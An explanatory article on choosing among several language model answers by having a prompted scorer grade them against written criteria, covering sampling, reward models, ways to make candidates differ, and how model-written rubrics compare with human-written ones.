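# Choosing among several language model answers by scoring them on explicit criteria

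## What the method is and where it comes from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same prompt in many different ways. One way to steer it without retraining is to have it write several answers and return the best one. A language model, often the same one, chooses by grading each answer on named properties such as accuracy or tone. Whoever runs the system describes these properties in ordinary language, and changing the wording can change which answer is returned.

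A *candidate* is one of the answers to choose from. The *generator* is the model that writes the candidates, and the *scorer* (many papers write "judge") is the model that grades them. A *criterion* is a property the scorer grades candidates on, and a *rubric* is the full list of criteria for a prompt, with their weights if there are any.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write as

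$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $H$ tokens, and $y_h$ is its $h$-th token.

Suppose a customer has asked for a refund and the reply so far runs "Unfortunately, your". The model might give "request" a probability of 0.5 and "order" a probability of 0.2. One run draws "request" and another draws "order". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two replies can soon differ widely, with one ending in an offer of store credit and the other in a flat refusal. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token every time, and repeated runs give nearly the same text. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

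A prompt determines a probability distribution over answers, and any single answer is one draw from it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) accordingly defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to distributions over responses.

### Two ways to get a score

Choosing among draws requires some number that says which is better. The older source of that number is a *reward model*, a separate model that people train for the purpose. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number $r$, and adjust the whole until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. The usual assumption links the two numbers to the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

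$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Only the difference between rewards matters, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

The recipe needs many human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons for summarisation alone, and labelling their training set took thousands of hours.

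A prompted scorer needs no such data set. It is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, a candidate and a written instruction to grade. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the criteria typically cover properties such as correctness, relevance, coherence and whether the answer follows instructions. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) reproduces a dialogue version of the instruction from G-Eval, a 2023 scoring method. The instruction contains a task description, the criteria, evaluation steps, the conversation and the reply, and ends with a request for a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. It also describes the ends of the scale. For informativeness, a 1 means that the reply merely repeats the earlier conversation, and a 5 means that it contains appropriate and correct information.

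Adding a new criterion to a prompted scorer means adding a sentence to the instruction, while a reward model usually needs new comparisons and another round of training.

### The procedure

The method has four steps.

1. *Generate.* Send the same prompt to the generator $n$ times, with some randomness in the sampling, and keep the $n$ candidates.
2. *Score.* Have the scorer grade every candidate on every criterion. Write $s_k(y_i)$ for the grade of candidate $y_i$ on criterion $k$.
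3. *Combine.* Turn each candidate's grades into one total. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, $S(y_i) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y_i)$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$.
4. *Return.* Give the user the candidate with the highest total and discard the rest.

*Best-of-n* means drawing $n$ complete candidates and returning the one with the highest score, whatever the source of the score. This method is a form of best-of-n in which a prompted model scores the candidates against a rubric.

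In an invented example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks for a refund on day 41. The generator writes three replies. Reply A states the policy correctly and explains how to apply for store credit instead, but it is curt enough to be rude. Reply B is polite but a little vague about the policy, and it offers to pass the case to a colleague. Reply C is warm and mostly correct, but it suggests almost no next steps for the customer. The scorer grades each reply out of 10.

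| Reply | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Tone | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 9 | 21 |

Reply A wins, so the shop sends an unhappy customer the rudest of the three replies. This happens because equal weights let an extra point for accuracy make up for a lost point for tone. Other rules for combining the same grades would pick a different reply. If the scorer had given A a 9 for accuracy, all three replies would have tied at 21. A language model's grades can easily change by a point between runs, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that A is better, even by the shop's own rubric.

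### What "reward-model-free" means

People sometimes call this method reward-model-free. The label is accurate only in the sense that nobody collects preference data and trains a separate model to do the scoring.

Whether the method uses a reward model depends on how widely one defines the term. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* uses it for any function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for preferable responses. A prompted scorer fits that definition, or is at least meant to. Lambert also discusses the prompted judge under the heading "generative reward modeling". Under the wide definition, the method does have a reward model, which someone creates by writing a prompt.

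The method doesn't require training a new reward model, but an earlier one may have influenced the scorer. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model grades the chat model's answers and training pushes the chat model towards higher grades. A scorer trained this way may well share some preferences of the people who compared answers to train the reward model, including preferences that the rubric doesn't mention.

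The total in the last column of the table is a *proxy score*, a stand-in for the quality the shop cares about. Huang and colleagues write $r^\star$ for the true reward, which might be whether a program passes its tests or whether people prefer the answer, and $\hat r$ for the imperfect estimate used to select an answer. They note that $\hat r$ may come from the model that generated the answers. The distinction between true reward and estimate applies to both prompted and trained scorers.

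An experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how far scores can diverge from correctness. Scorers from the Llama and Mistral model families graded 1,920 candidate solutions to programming problems, which had already been checked with unit tests. They graded the same candidates under a strict and a lenient instruction that differed by one word. Changing that word alone took the scorers from rejecting too many solutions to badly overrating them.

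### Neighbouring methods

Three other techniques have similar aims. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affects all its later answers, whereas selection leaves the model unchanged but requires extra candidates for every prompt. Majority voting also generates many answers, but it returns the most common final answer, so it needs answers that can match, such as numbers. Best-of-n with a reward model follows the same steps as this method, except that a trained model supplies the score. Lambert notes that techniques related to best-of-n often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query.

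### Origins

Sampling several outputs and ranking them predates the prompted scorer. Between 2020 and 2023, the main change was the source of the ranking.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used it mainly for further training, but they also used it for best-of-n selection. For comparison, they ran best-of-n with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a clearly lower level of human preference.

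A year later Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the approach to school mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. For each test problem they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

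The closest ancestor of scoring on named criteria is probably Google's dialogue system LaMDA. As *LaMDA* (2022) describes, a single model both wrote candidate replies and rated them. The system first dropped replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the remainder by

$$3 \cdot P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and sent the top one. The same paper gives a good reason for using more than one criterion: a trivial bot that replies "I don't know" to any question and "Ok" to anything else still counts as sensible 70% of the time. LaMDA already had the four steps and the weighted sum. It was not reward-model-free, though, because its developers had trained it to produce the ratings from crowdworkers' labels.

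Majority voting selects an answer without a trained ranker. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and took the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on the mathematics problems of Cobbe and colleagues from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that voting applies only where the answer comes from a fixed set. It can't choose among three letters to a customer, for example, because they would almost never match word for word.

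Choosing among open-ended answers still required a person or model to read them. In December 2022, *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* showed that a model could be prompted to check its own candidate answers to reasoning problems, without training a separate verifier. The same month, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model two responses to a harmful request and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which was better according to a principle written in plain English. The model's choices, based on about ten such principles, replaced human labels for harmlessness. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, or reward model, that guided further training, not to select answers for users. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a single principle, roughly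 "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (June 2023) gave the prompted scorer its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its best-known support. The paper found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That figure comes from comparing answers by different chatbots. Answers by one model to the same prompt are usually more alike, so it would be unwise to expect the same rate of agreement when the scorer chooses among them.

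In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) sample eight candidate answers and prompt models to compare them two at a time, each time on one aspect such as logical soundness, with a vote to settle each comparison. They do not train any component. To test whether they could steer the selection, they added a conciseness aspect with three times the weight of the others and selected again from the same candidates. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the selected solutions became 13% shorter on average for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. Accuracy fell by at most three problems in any of the conciseness settings they tried, on AIME or on a second mathematics competition.

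### What selection cannot do

Those shorter solutions were already among the eight, since selection can only return an answer that the generator has produced. In the refund example, the shop would like a letter with A's facts and C's warmth, which might score 10, 9 and 9. Changing the rubric's weights can't produce that letter, because it isn't among the candidates. The shop would need to generate more letters or have one rewritten. Bai and colleagues used rewriting in another stage of their work, where the model criticised and then revised its own response.

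On hard problems, this limit can matter far more than the quality of the scoring. Guan and Du sorted their system's failures by cause, using 16 candidates per problem. GPT-5.2 produced no correct candidate for 57% of the problems from HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. The system passed over a correct candidate on only 1.1% of them, so a perfect scorer would have raised accuracy from 41.9% to about 43%.

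Huang and colleagues express the limit through *coverage*, a measure of how readily the generator produces the answers one would want. If there is a single ideal answer, their coverage coefficient $C$ is one divided by the probability that the generator writes it, so an answer that turns up once in a thousand draws has $C = 1000$. They prove that for any selection algorithm there are cases in which the result falls short of the ideal by at least

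$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error of the proxy score. An imperfect scorer therefore does more damage when good answers are rare: at the same scoring error, making the ideal answer a hundred times rarer raises this minimum shortfall tenfold.

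## Producing candidate answers that differ

If a shop's model writes eight refund letters that are near-copies of each other, the scorer's choice hardly matters, and the shop pays for eight letters to get the quality of one. The gain from selection depends on how much the candidates vary in quality, how well the scores track that quality, and how many candidates there are. When scores and quality jointly follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of the top-scored candidate is

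$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' quality for the prompt. The *within-prompt correlation* $\rho$ measures how well scores track quality among those candidates. The last factor, $m_n$, is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.4 for eight draws and 1.8 for sixteen.

Suppose quality is measured on a ten-point scale and $\rho$ is 0.5. If $\sigma$ is 1, picking the best of eight candidates gains about 0.7 points over picking one at random. If the candidates are near-copies, $\sigma$ might be 0.1. The gain is then 0.07 points, and eight more candidates add less than 0.02.

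A method that increases spread can also lower $\mu$ or $\rho$, so more spread isn't always better. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about small models that read both images and text. Random sampling gives answers of widely varying quality, but the model's own confidence, which serves as the score, tracks quality poorly among the less likely answers. Altering the input and taking the most probable answer each time gives less spread, but higher average quality and, by the paper's analysis, a larger $\rho\sigma$.

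### How tuning narrows the output

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much answers varied after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose intermediate versions are public. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. To compare meanings, they converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the distances between pairs of embeddings. This average fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two finished assistants. On school mathematics problems, 16 answers amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones.

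The training data affected when each assistant lost variety. One learned from the worked solutions of just two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety in that first stage. The other learned from a broader mix. It lost 38% in the first stage and another 23% during training on preference pairs.

Human raters may be part of the cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the more typical text, meaning the text with the higher probability under a base model. The researchers therefore model the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Preference training normally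 includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. Its ideal result is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$ larger than 1, which favours answers that were already common. If the base model gives three equally useful replies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an exponent of 3 changes these to 78%, 17% and 5%.

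Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The assistants were also much more accurate than the base model. On school mathematics, the base model was right 56% of the time, and a majority vote over 16 answers added 24 points. One of the assistants was right 93% of the time on its first attempt, without any selection.

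A fairer test of variety holds accuracy constant. Two versions of Olmo 3 each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The version with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the texts they should match, and that whether the outputs are too varied or too narrow depends on the model and the data set.

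### Voting among open-ended answers

In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (November 2026), Ahmed and Elafifi tested how much selection can gain from such narrow output. They assembled 250 prompts in three tiers: 120 open-ended requests such as brainstorming and creative writing, 80 questions that mostly have a known answer in prose, and 50 mathematics problems with an exact answer. Three small assistants, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, wrote up to 64 answers to each prompt.

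The researchers chose among the answers with a form of voting that works on free text. Their software computes an embedding of each answer, groups the answers by meaning, and returns the most central member of the largest group. For mathematics, it returns the most common final result. GPT-4o mini was used only to grade the returned answers from 1 to 10, not to choose them. As a check, two authors rated 100 open-ended answers blind, and their ranking correlated with GPT-4o mini's at 0.79.

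Voting raised accuracy on mathematics by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. On open-ended text, it never added more than 0.30 points on the ten-point scale. For Qwen, the model studied most closely, voting made no measurable difference on the prose questions. In a larger run on 200 mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59% with one answer to 67.5% with 32.

The open-ended answers left little to choose from, since the largest group held 97% of Qwen's answers for the median prompt. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and varied only in which factors they listed. Answers from the base version of the same model varied far more, and the largest group held a median of 38% of them. A tuned model with 7 billion parameters gave answers as concentrated as the small model's, which suggests that tuning matters more than size, although this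 check used only 20 prompts.

Ahmed and Elafifi tried two ways of restoring the variety. On a separate set of 40 prompts, voting over the base model's answers scored 6.20, well below the 7.75 for a single answer from the tuned model. They ran the base model without a chat format, which may have lowered its score. They also raised the tuned model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5. This made single answers 0.81 points worse, and voting recovered only 0.17, so the result was still 0.64 points below a single answer at temperature 1.0.

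This study tested voting, not scoring on criteria. A vote returns the most typical answer, so an unusually good letter loses, whereas a scorer with a rubric could pick it. The 0.30 points are therefore not an upper limit for rubric-based selection. The lack of variety would limit a scorer too, but the measure probably overstates that lack, because it can group together answers that share a template but differ in content. Ahmed and Elafifi ran the voting only on small models, and today's leading models may behave differently.

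### Differences in wording and in substance

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o gave five answers about the best car to buy in 2023, all recommending the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in different words. The researchers count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't qualify. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with 79% of the labels on the remaining 100.

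NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers. The first of its two measures is the number of different answers among ten samples. GPT-4o averaged 2.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8, and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B 6.7. The second measure also takes quality into account, for a user who reads the answers in order and continues after each one with probability $p = 0.8$:

$$U = \frac{v_1 + p\,v_2 + p^2 v_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} v_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

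where $k$ is the number of answers, and $v_i$ is a quality score from 1 to 10 if answer $i$ is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. By this measure Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.8 and GPT-4o 3.3, because many of the small model's varied answers were poor. The discount for later answers suits a reader who may stop early. It suits best-of-n less well, since the scorer reads every candidate.

Newer work also finds that models' answers vary too little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models on the NoveltyBench prompts taken from real chats and compared each model's 50 answers with an ideal set of 50 distinct, top-quality answers. The best model reached 23.8% of the ideal. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) describes even frontier models as substantially less diverse than people, and warns that raw diversity is a misleading measure when many outputs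 are bad.

Counting different words can be a misleading way to measure how much answers differ. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing task, tuning raised a measure of varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A set of answers can have a high average distance and still contain duplicates. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep the average distance between its answers high, then asked it to recommend cities to visit. Two cities dominated the answers. Four answers made up of two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, have an average distance of 0.67, because four of the six comparisons have distance 1 and two have distance 0. Four answers that all differ from each other by 0.5 offer more choice but average only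 0.5. Chen and colleagues instead use the determinant of the matrix of similarities between answers, which is 0 for the duplicated pairs and about 0.31 for the four different answers. They use it to train more varied models, but it could also be used to check a set of candidates.

The useful differences between candidates depend on the criterion. NoveltyBench might count two refund letters as duplicates if they state the same policy and one is only kinder, but that difference is useful for scoring tone. Scoring accuracy or helpfulness requires candidates that make different claims or offer different things, such as store credit in one letter and a call from a colleague in another. If the rubric grades only accuracy and the letters differ only in phrasing, any difference in their scores is an error by the scorer.

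### Raising the temperature

The simplest source of variety is to send the same prompt $n$ times with a higher temperature. Behind the setting is a division, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains. The model gives every token $i$ a number $z_i$, and the software divides it by the temperature $T$ before turning the numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

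In the earlier refund example, "request" was 2.5 times as likely as "order". It would be 6.25 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, and only 1.8 times as likely at 1.5. At higher temperatures, some of the tokens that become more likely are bad, and the model has hundreds of chances to pick one in a long answer. Chen and colleagues add that the extra variation is often shallow, affecting individual tokens more than ideas.

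The system must generate $n$ complete answers, but it can run the calls at the same time, so the user may wait little longer than for one.

The best temperature depends on how many answers are drawn. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measures the chance that at least one of $K$ answers is correct, and compares a single temperature with the theoretically best mixture of temperatures. The mixture did better, but usually only modestly once the single temperature was tuned to $K$. This measure assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer afterwards. A fallible scorer may miss it among the bad answers that a high temperature also produces, so a lower temperature may work better.

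### Asking for a list, or for one more

One can ask a model for several different answers in a single response instead of drawing them independently. The model then writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Another option is to ask for one answer at a time and include the earlier answers in each new prompt.

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches with independent sampling on the school mathematics problems of Cobbe and colleagues. They used five versions of Qwen3 with the same sampling settings throughout, and aimed for five solutions per problem, except in the one-pass method, where the model decided how many to write. They measured variety by extracting each solution's arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18, and calculating what share of the steps in each set of solutions were distinct.

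| Qwen3 version | At least one correct: independent | One pass | One at a time | Distinct steps: independent | One pass | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 95% | 91% | 90% | 33% | 56% | 60% |
| 8B | 93% | 91% | 92% | 35% | 64% | 80% |
| 14B | 96% | 94% | 83% | 32% | 57% | 59% |
| 4B-Instruct | 94% | 91% | 90% | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| 4B-Thinking | 94% | 79% | 92% | 31% | 65% | 62% |

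Troshin and colleagues conclude that the two alternatives give more variety at comparable quality. For best-of-n, the left half of the table matters more, because a perfect scorer could solve exactly the problems that have at least one correct candidate. Independent sampling does best there for all five models. Average accuracy also dropped sharply in two cases, from 94% to 73% when the 14B model wrote solutions one at a time, and from 89% to 73% when the Thinking version wrote them in one pass.

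The comparison isn't quite even because the one-pass method yielded only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions on average, which gave it fewer chances to include a correct one. A smaller set also tends to have a higher share of distinct steps, since it has less room for repetition. Some of the lost accuracy came from solutions that the software could not parse. The models also solve about 90% of these problems already, which left little room for extra variety to help.

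The methods also differ in the compute and time they need. The one-pass method needs a single call, and a reasoning model can think once for the whole list, but the model must write a long output in sequence. Asking for one answer at a time takes $n$ calls in a row, each with a longer prompt than the last.

On open-ended prompts, asking for a list of answers works better than asking for one at a time. Liu and colleagues compared requests for one answer, two answers and all possible answers, with 50 answers per question in total. The best model for each request reached 18.5%, 19.7% and 23.8% of the ideal set, respectively. But quality fell and became more erratic further down the long lists, and answers requested singly were better on average. Requesting several short lists may be a reasonable compromise.

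The evidence on whether requesting answers one at a time produces variety seems to conflict. In NoveltyBench, three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when the researchers kept asking for a different answer with the earlier ones in view. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite on competition mathematics and programming. Models that could see their earlier solutions reasoned less and wrote more similar solutions, sometimes repeating a program word for word. For programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, average similarity was 0.88 with independent sampling and about 0.96 with earlier solutions in view. Independent sampling also gave better results, even when Gu and colleagues assumed the best answer would always be selected. Adding up to 32,000 tokens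 of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy, so prompt length was not the main reason for the gap.

The wording of the request probably explains part of the contradiction. Gu and colleagues prompted the model with "Please re-answer" or told it to find and fix problems in its last answer, but they didn't ask for a different answer in either case. The task matters too, since there is little reason to produce another answer when the model already rates its first as the only correct one.

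In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to retranslate a sentence "for a better version", then selected the best attempt with an automatic quality measure. With few attempts, the candidates were more varied and the selected translations were better than with independent sampling. At 30 attempts, human annotators found the selected translations more fluent but less accurate than those from independent sampling. The researchers suspect that the source sentence has less influence on the translation as the conversation grows.

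### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a variant of the list called verbalized sampling. The prompt asks the model to write, say, five responses, each with its probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. They reason that a tuned model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. The prompt can also require each response's probability to be below some threshold, and a lower threshold increases variety. For selection, the stated probabilities can be discarded once the model has written the answers.

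Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did. Asking for an ordinary list is a fairer comparison, and for jokes it produced most of the gain. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For poems, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

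Generating 30 candidates takes six calls instead of 30 when each call returns five responses. Lists and the basic form of verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. The researchers report that very long lists lower quality, so they split the work over several calls.

### Varying the prompt or the plan

In NoveltyBench, paraphrasing the prompt before each call did little to make answers differ, as did a general instruction to be a "producer of unique answers". Asking the model to take a different approach in each call is more promising because it directly targets the substance of the answers.

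For programming, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduces PlanSearch, in which the model first writes several observations about the problem, then combines them into different plans in ordinary language, and finally turns the plans into code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this nearly doubled the performance of the best model without search, although part of that gain must come simply from writing many programs. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) includes a lighter version, in which one prompt asks for a short idea, such as using a recursive function, and forbids writing the program.

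Planning takes extra model calls, and a bad plan can spoil the candidate built on it, but whoever writes the plans controls how the candidates differ. The shop could request one letter that offers store credit, one that passes the case to a colleague and one that explains how to appeal.

Software can also enforce variety by rejecting any candidate that is too close to an earlier one and asking the model for another. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) tested this on criticisms of scientific papers, with 512 candidates per paper. Independent sampling, even with prompts that assigned different reviewer personas, found 80 of 178 known issues. Rejecting near-duplicates and listing them as forbidden raised this to 140, but used about five times as many tokens, and the last 128 candidates per paper added only nine issues. A system that returns a single answer rarely needs such thorough coverage,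 so a handful of different plans is probably the better choice for the shop.

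## Writing the criteria and scoring each answer against them

Once the shop has several letters that really differ, it needs criteria for choosing among them.

### Where the criteria come from

The simplest rubric is a fixed list that applies to every prompt, such as the shop's accuracy, helpfulness and tone. LaMDA's ratings worked this way. The list takes almost no work to reuse, but it can't include criteria specific to one request. If a customer asks for a reply in Spanish, none of the shop's three criteria clearly covers the language.

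A person can instead write a list for one prompt. Physicians did this for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. They wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), and *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports that 262 physicians did the work. A shop can't do this for every letter, but it could write one list for each common type of request, such as late returns.

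A language model can also write the list, usually from the prompt alone and before any grading. This takes one extra call per prompt. The grader should score all the candidates against the same list, because a score on one list is weak evidence of how an answer would do on another.

### Vague and checkable criteria

Here are two versions of one criterion for the refund letters:

- *Vague:* The reply is helpful.
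- *Checkable:* The reply names at least one thing the customer can still do, such as apply for store credit.

Two careful readers could disagree about the vague version. They can settle the checkable one by pointing to a sentence in the letter.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives models a short style guide for writing criteria. Each criterion should have an explicit condition for passing, test only one requirement, and make sense without outside references or other criteria. The scorer sees only the answer and one criterion, without the original prompt. "Says that the shop accepts returns for 30 days" would meet the guide's requirements, but "Follows the shop's policy" would not, because the scorer may not know the policy.

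A checkable criterion can still be useless for choosing. If every letter gives the correct return period, that criterion adds the same amount to every total. Tkachenko and colleagues look for such cases by collecting five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and computing for each criterion $c$

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

A value near 0 means that the criterion doesn't separate the two models. The system deletes any criterion with a value below −0.10, because weak answers pass it noticeably more often than strong ones. Best-of-n requires separating several answers by the same model, and even a criterion with a high value may not do that.

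### The gap between model-written and human-written criteria

Models write much worse rubrics than people do, at least for hard cases. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap by keeping the scorer the same and changing only the rubric. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing data sets in which people had marked the better answer. The prompts cover chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, coding, and safety. The researchers favoured pairs likely to fool a scorer, for example because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

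Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most final lists have four to six criteria. Each scorer then chose the better answer in every pair under three conditions, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | No rubric | Rubric written by the scorer | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
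| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven scorers in this comparison did better with human rubrics than with self-written ones, by 22 to 28 points. Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two human criteria per prompt, picked at random.

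Five automatic methods for writing criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human one. In one case, a user asked what savings of 120,000 would be worth after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the scorer preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The accuracy gap was largest on safety prompts, where the right answer is often a refusal. Accuracy on these prompts was 25% to 39% with self-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human ones.

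Scorers were unreliable even with good criteria. Some noted that an answer failed an essential requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

A typical user would probably gain less than the 22 to 28 points, because the pairs were hard by design. On easier pairs, a self-written rubric can make a model's judgments worse. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three broader benchmarks with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

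*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) found a similar risk with two small scorers. Most self-written rubrics barely changed the scorer's confidence in the right answer. The researchers had GPT-5 grade the rubrics and compared the best with the worst on 300 hard pairs. The scorer built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a highly graded one and 49.3% with a poorly graded one. GPT-5 graded partly on whether a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. In actual use nobody knows the preferred answer in advance, so good rubrics would be harder to pick out.

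Newer work has only slightly narrowed the gap between model-written and human rubrics. In November 2026, Deng and colleagues tested 230 RubricBench pairs with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as the scorer. It was right 47.0% of the time with no rubric, 47.1% with rubrics that Qwen3.7-flash wrote from the prompt, and 75.1% with human rubrics. Their method, which reuses human criteria from earlier prompts, including prompts on other topics, raised accuracy to 53.3%. For example, the rubric for a request for a hotel under $300 in total can reuse a requirement from a restaurant rubric that a total include every mandatory fee. Rubrics that the newer Qwen3.8-flash wrote from the prompt alone were slightly more accurate, at 54.9%, and adding the reuse method raised that by only one point.

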